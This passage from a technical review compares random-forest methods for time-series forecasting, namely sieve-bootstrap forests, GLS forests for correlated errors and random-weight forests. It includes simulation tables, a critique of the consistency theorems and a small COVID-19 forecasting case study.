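3. Draw residuals $\varepsilon^*_t$ one at a time, with replacement.
4. Generate a new series from the fitted equation,

$$Y^*_t = \hat\mu + \sum_{j=1}^{p}\hat\phi_j\,(Y^*_{t-j}-\hat\mu) + \varepsilon^*_t,$$

where $\hat\mu$ is the estimated mean and the $\hat\phi_j$ are the estimated coefficients. The algorithm repeats the last two steps for every tree, forms pairs from the new series and grows the tree on them.

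For the eight-value series, the mean is 0.625 and a fit with one lag gives a coefficient of 0.66. Suppose the simulated series starts at 1 and the first two residuals drawn are 1.58 and −1.10. The next values are then 2.45 and 0.73, neither of which occurs in the original series. The simulated series has no joints between blocks, so every pair of consecutive values follows the fitted model. A forecast can also fall outside the range of the original outcomes, because the leaves average simulated outcomes rather than original ones.

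Fokam and colleagues compared seven methods on 24 distinct processes (they count 25, but two have identical settings). Most were autoregressions, moving averages (in which each value combines the latest two shocks) or mixtures of the two. The rest included series with long memory and GARCH series, in which the size of the shocks varies predictably but their sign does not. For each process, they simulated 1,000 series at each length of 100, 500 and 1,000 values. The table gives each method's average rank by median squared error, where 1 is best. The five-step forecasts are repeated, not direct.

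| Method | One step ahead | Five steps ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Linear autoregression alone | 1.40 | 1.45 |
| Sieve-bootstrap forest | 1.64 | 1.55 |
| Forest, ordinary bootstrap | 4.72 | 4.43 |
| Forest, circular blocks | 4.72 | 4.47 |
| Forest, moving blocks | 5.17 | 5.24 |
| Forest, non-overlapping blocks | 5.18 | 5.29 |
| Forest, stationary bootstrap | 5.17 | 5.57 |

The sieve forest reduced the median squared error by up to 13% at one step and 16% at five steps compared with the other forests. But the linear autoregression that generated its training data ranked slightly better. The trees can learn only what the fitted equation already contains about the series. With many trees, their average approaches a stepped approximation to the fitted line, so on these processes the forest mostly reproduces the autoregression's forecasts.

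None of the four block schemes had a better average rank than the ordinary bootstrap. Fokam and colleagues kept the default settings of rangerts, including its block length of 10. They suggest that blocks may work better on seasonal series, since the earlier experiments in which blocks did better used seasonal data.

They also report that the sieve forest's trees were more varied. Each tree is fitted to new lag vectors as well as new outcomes, so trees grown from the same original data differ more. Averaging removes this variation, so this variation alone cannot explain the improvement. A simpler explanation is that the simulated data impose a linear relation, which is correct for these processes.

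The method did less well when the moving-average part was strong, though it still beat the other forests. A moving average with coefficient 0.8 is equivalent to an autoregression with infinitely many lags. The autoregressive coefficient at lag $k$ has size $0.8^k$, which stays above 0.1 for ten lags. The algorithm chose an average order of only 4.7 for the moving-average series.

Simulation also takes more time and memory. A block forest needs to store only the row numbers it draws, while the sieve forest must generate a whole series and its lags for every tree. The sieve forest ran in 0.06 seconds on average, compared with 0.03 to 0.04 for the other forests, and at worst it took about twice as long.

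### When the linear model is wrong

For every process that Fokam and colleagues simulated, the best forecast is a linear function of past values or a constant. Forecasters usually choose a forest because they expect the best forecast to be nonlinear.

Suppose the next value is 1 plus a standard normal error when the latest value lies between −1.05 and 1.05, and −1 plus such an error otherwise. The two cases are equally common. The series is symmetric around zero, and its future depends on the size of the latest value but not on its sign, so every autocorrelation is zero. A linear autoregression therefore has no predictive value. The simulated series are practically independent noise, and the sieve forest always forecasts about 0, with an expected squared error of 2. The true regression function has an expected squared error of 1, which a forest grown on the original pairs can approach with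 enough data.

Fokam and colleagues point out that the sieve bootstrap is valid for more general processes than the linear model it fits, though that validity depends on the statistic. In this example, the standard error of the mean depends only on the autocovariances, so the sieve gives it correctly, but it loses the regression function completely.

Outside predictors cause a similar problem. Fokam and colleagues mention that forests can use them as an advantage over linear autoregressions. But their algorithm simulates the series from its own past alone, so the simulated outcomes would have no relation to, say, temperature. The trees could learn temperature's effect only if the fitted model included it. Fokam and colleagues leave the method's consistency to future work.

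### Cuts and leaf values for correlated errors

Saha, Basu and Datta (2020), in *Random forests for spatially dependent data*, change the calculations inside each tree. They designed their method for spatial measurements, where errors at nearby places are similar, but also propose it for time series. Their model is $Y_i = f(X_i)+U_i$ with correlated errors $U_i$.

An ordinary leaf average is a least squares estimate that treats the errors as uncorrelated. Generalised least squares (GLS) uses their covariance matrix $\Sigma$ to reduce the weight of observations that share much of their error. Let $Y$ be the column of outcomes and $Z$ a matrix with one row per pair and one column per leaf, containing 1 where the pair lies in the leaf and 0 elsewhere. With $Q=\Sigma^{-1}$, the leaf values $\hat\beta$ minimise

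$$(Y-Z\beta)^\top Q\,(Y-Z\beta), \qquad\text{so}\qquad \hat\beta=(Z^\top QZ)^{-1}Z^\top QY.$$

The gain from a cut is the resulting drop in this loss, divided by the number of pairs. Each cut changes the values of all leaves, because a pair's error contains information about the errors of correlated pairs in other leaves. If $Q$ is the identity matrix, the method reduces to Breiman's forest.

For example, suppose one leaf contains the outcomes 3 and 1 and another contains 5 and 3, so the ordinary averages are 2 and 4. Suppose also that the errors have equal variance and are independent, except that the 3 in the first leaf and the 5 in the second come from neighbouring dates and their errors have a correlation of 0.8. Both of these outcomes are above their leaf averages, probably in part because of the same disturbance. GLS therefore gives them less weight, and the leaf values become 1.71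 and 3.71.

To make the trees differ, Saha and colleagues transform the outcomes into uncorrelated combinations, $\Sigma^{-1/2}Y$, and resample those. For errors that follow an autoregression of order one with coefficient $\rho$, each combination after the first is proportional to $Y_t-\rho Y_{t-1}$. The algorithm applies the same transformation to $Z$ and draws the rows one at a time, so it doesn't need blocks. Because $\Sigma$ is unknown in practice, they grow an ordinary forest, estimate the covariance from its residuals and use that estimate as a "working" covariance in the GLS forest.

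One of their experiments has a single predictor and a function that jumps from 1 to 1.5 at 0.5. The errors are evenly spaced along a line and correlated as in a first-order autoregression. Over 100 simulated data sets, the ordinary and GLS criteria both peaked near 0.5 on average, but the threshold chosen by the ordinary criterion varied much more. In the main experiments, with 250 locations on a map, GLS forests estimated the regression function more accurately than ordinary forests in all 27 combinations of error variance, correlation and noise. The advantage grew with the variance of the spatial errors. None of these experiments used lagged outcomes as predictors.

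### The GLS theorem and lagged outcomes

Saha and colleagues prove that GLS forests are mean-square consistent when the errors are stationary and beta-mixing. The regression function must be additive with continuous components, and extreme errors must be rare. With normal errors, the number of leaves $t_N$ has to satisfy $t_N(\log N)^9/N \to 0$, as in Scornet and colleagues' theorem for independent data. Unlike Goehry's condition, this one has no extra factor for the block length. The mixing coefficients may shrink at any rate. Like several earlier theorems, this one lets every tree use the full data set.

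The working covariance may be wrong, but it must meet conditions that keep the calculation stable. For a working autoregression of order one, the theorem allows any coefficient between −1 and 1 if the errors are bounded. If they are unbounded, as normal errors are, the coefficient must be smaller than $1/(2\sqrt2)$, about 0.35, in absolute value. So when the errors are unbounded and the true coefficient is 0.8, the theorem covers only forests that correct for part of the correlation.

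The identity matrix always meets the conditions, so the theorem also shows that ordinary forests are consistent when the errors are beta-mixing. Saha and colleagues believed this was the first consistency result for forests with dependent data, although the theorems by Goehry and by Davis and Nielsen date from the same year.

The theorem does not cover forecasts from lagged outcomes. The proof that GLS leaf values converge to the true leaf averages assumes that the predictors of different observations are independent draws from a uniform distribution and are independent of all the errors. Lagged outcomes violate both conditions because they overlap across observations and contain past errors. An outside predictor such as temperature also violates the first condition if it is autocorrelated.

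This restriction is more than a technicality. Take two-step forecasts of the autoregression with coefficient 0.8, whose neighbouring errors have a correlation of 0.49. A forecaster might reasonably choose a working autoregression with coefficient 0.49. Apart from the first observation, GLS then fits

$$Y_{t+2}-0.49\,Y_{t+1} \approx f(Y_t)-0.49\,f(Y_{t-1}).$$

In large samples the fitted slope is 0.33, about half the correct value of 0.64. The previous pair's error, $0.8\,\varepsilon_t+\varepsilon_{t+1}$, contains the shock $\varepsilon_t$, which is also part of the lag $Y_t$. GLS subtracts a multiple of that error, which creates a correlation between lags and errors that ordinary least squares doesn't have.

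With the exact covariance of the two-step errors, the slope would again be 0.64. When the predictors are independent of the errors, an incorrect working covariance reduces only precision, but with lagged outcomes it can change what the forest estimates. For one-step forecasts, adding the missing lags is a safer way to deal with correlated errors.

### Random weights on the full series

Zhang and colleagues draw an independent, non-negative random weight with mean 1 for every pair and every tree. Each cut minimises the weighted squared deviations, and the forecast in each leaf is the weighted average of its outcomes. The weights are usually exponential, with density $e^{-w}$. Davis and Nielsen's forest without a bootstrap is the special case in which every weight is 1.

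The main theoretical result compares the forest $\hat f$ with an ideal version $\hat f^*$ that has the same leaves but uses the true average outcome in each. For a fixed number of lags and a long enough series,

$$\sup_x|\hat f(x)-\hat f^*(x)| \le C\,\frac{(\log T)^{3/2}}{\sqrt k}$$

with probability at least $1-6/T$, where $k$ is the minimum leaf size and $C$ a constant. Davis and Nielsen's bound has $(\log T)^2$ in the numerator. The series must be stationary with exponentially fading dependence, the regression function bounded, and the errors independent with tails no heavier than those of a normal distribution.

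Zhang and colleagues then state that the forest is uniformly consistent over all lag vectors if $f$ is Lipschitz continuous, $k$ grows faster than $(\log T)^3$, and the trees follow rules similar to Davis and Nielsen's. In a further theorem, the number of lags can grow at least in proportion to the length of the series, provided that few of them matter and the cuts find those few.

The theorem with a fixed number of lags states uniform consistency over an unlimited range, which is too strong. No forest can estimate the earlier example, $f(x)=\sin x$, uniformly over all $x$, yet it meets the theorem's conditions if the errors are normal and the only predictor is drawn independently each time from a normal distribution. The proof needs $f$ to be smooth as a function of the predictor's rank, but only the theorem for many lags assumes this. Convergence over any bounded range is still plausible.

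The theorem also retains a restriction on the joint density of the lags. This restriction excludes most series with normal errors and several lags, including those that Zhang and colleagues simulate. They acknowledge that their bound is no better for a forest than for a single tree. The bound also holds when all weights are 1, so it is no reason to prefer random weights to equal ones.

### Are random weights different from the bootstrap?

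Zhang and colleagues argue for random weights because the bootstrap "inherently disrupts the temporal dependence structure" of a series, whereas weighting keeps the series intact. But a tree ignores the order of its rows, so this distinction doesn't matter when the tree is fitted. An ordinary bootstrap also gives each pair a random weight, equal to the number of times the pair appears in the sample.

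| Property of the weights, for $N$ pairs | Ordinary bootstrap | Exponential weights |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1 | 1 |
| Variance | $1-1/N$ | 1 |
| Covariance between two pairs | $-1/N$ | 0 |
| Share of pairs with weight zero | about 37% | 0 |

A random-weight forest with exponential weights is a forest grown with the Bayesian bootstrap, which Donald Rubin introduced in 1981. This method gives the observations random weights that sum to 1, with every such set of weights equally likely. Drawing independent exponential variables and dividing each by their total produces these weights. The division does not affect a tree, because it cancels out of the leaf averages and rescales the gains from all cuts equally.

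The bound for random weights even extends to the ordinary bootstrap. It allows weights from a Poisson distribution with mean 1, which are whole numbers. Given that $T$ such weights add up to $T$, they have exactly the distribution of ordinary bootstrap counts for $T$ pairs. They add up to $T$ with probability of about $1/\sqrt{2\pi T}$, and the bound fails with probability of at most $6/T$. For a tree grown on an ordinary bootstrap sample, the probability of failure is therefore at most about $15/\sqrt T$, which also goes to zero. (The minimum leaf size must count original pairs, not copies.)

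Unlike ordinary bootstrap weights, exponential weights are never zero, so the forest has no out-of-bag observations and needs another way to estimate its error. They also vary the trees less when the leaves are very small. In the earlier example of fully grown trees with one predictor, every random-weight tree forecasts the outcome of the nearest pair, whatever the weights. Averaging therefore leaves the variance of the forecast's noise at $\sigma^2$, compared with $0.46\sigma^2$ under the ordinary bootstrap. Neither exponential weights nor the ordinary bootstrap makes the weights of neighbouring pairs rise and fall together, as block resampling does.

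### What the simulations compare

Zhang and colleagues simulated three nonlinear series and forecast the 100 values that followed training sets of 500, 1,000 or 2,000. They used 100 trees and minimum leaf sizes of 54, 88 and 135. For the random-weight forests, they made either a third or all of the predictors available at each cut, and for the block forest they used moving blocks of 10. The errors had a standard deviation of 1, so a perfect forecast would have an RMSE of about 1.

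The table shows results for 2,000 training values. Series A depends on its values one, three and five steps earlier, and series B on those one and three steps earlier. Each number in brackets is the number of predictors considered at each cut, rounded down. Zhang and colleagues do not give this number for the block forest, so the figure shown is an assumed one, the square root of the number of predictors, which is the default in the ranger package.

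| Series and lags supplied | Random weights, a third of predictors | Block forest | Random weights, all predictors |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, 3 lags | 2.08 (1) | 2.08 (1) | 2.06 (3) |
| B, 2 lags | 1.73 (1) | 1.73 (1) | 1.73 (2) |
| B, 3 lags | 1.38 (1) | 1.38 (1) | 1.10 (3) |
| A, 5 lags | 1.47 (1) | 1.27 (2) | 1.20 (5) |
| A, 15 lags | 1.34 (5) | 1.49 (3) | 1.20 (15) |
| A, 50 lags | 1.35 (16) | 1.59 (7) | 1.20 (50) |

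Zhang and colleagues conclude that random weights outperform blocks and are less affected by unnecessary lags. However, the difference may instead come from the number of predictors each method considers at a time. In the first three rows, where both methods would consider one, their errors are the same, and they also agree to within 0.01 for the shorter training sets. In the other rows, the method that considers more predictors has the lower error. The third series fits this explanation less well. With 16 predictors, the block forest would consider four by default and the random-weight forest would consider a third of them, or five, but their errors were 1.57 and 1.44.

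The ordinary forest did far worse than either, with an RMSE of 2.28 or 2.29 on series A for every number of lags from 3 to 50. The added lags that reduced the block forest's error from 2.08 to 1.27 did not improve the ordinary forest. Resampling cannot explain this, because ordinary resamples contain the same relation between lags and outcomes. Fokam and colleagues also found ordinary and block forests to be similarly accurate. A fault in the baseline or its settings seems more likely.

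Zhang and colleagues also tried three distributions for the weights (exponential, lognormal and the square root of a gamma variable) and found little difference. All three have a mean of 1 and a variance of about 1, like bootstrap counts, so the researchers varied the shape of the distribution but not its spread.

### Twenty-one days of COVID-19 cases

For the real-data test, Zhang and colleagues used daily COVID-19 cases in the UK, with 740 days for training and the last 21 days, from April 25 to May 15, 2022, held out. They took the daily change in the logarithm of cases and subtracted its value a week earlier to remove the trend and weekly pattern. They grew 250 trees with a minimum leaf size of 5 and used blocks of 5 days. The table gives the RMSE in cases.

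| Method | 7 lags | 14 lags | 21 lags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random weights, a third of predictors | 932 | 959 | 888 |
| Random weights, all predictors | 898 | 951 | 918 |
| Block forest | 920 | 1,000 | 965 |
| Ordinary forest | 979 | 975 | 931 |
| GLS forest | 984 | 1,062 | 1,147 |

A seasonal linear model had an error of 1,047. A random-weight forest had the lowest error, 888, but this was the best of six random-weight results on the same test days. The GLS forest was the least accurate forest at every number of lags. This is consistent with the problem of using GLS with lagged outcomes, but doesn't establish it as the cause.

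The block forest's RMSE was 6% lower than the ordinary forest's with 7 lags, but 3 to 4% higher with 14 and 21. Even if the daily errors were independent and normal, an RMSE based on 21 days would have a standard error of about 15%. Comparing methods on the same days removes some of that uncertainty, but three weeks from one epidemic is too little data to rank forests whose errors differ by a few per cent.
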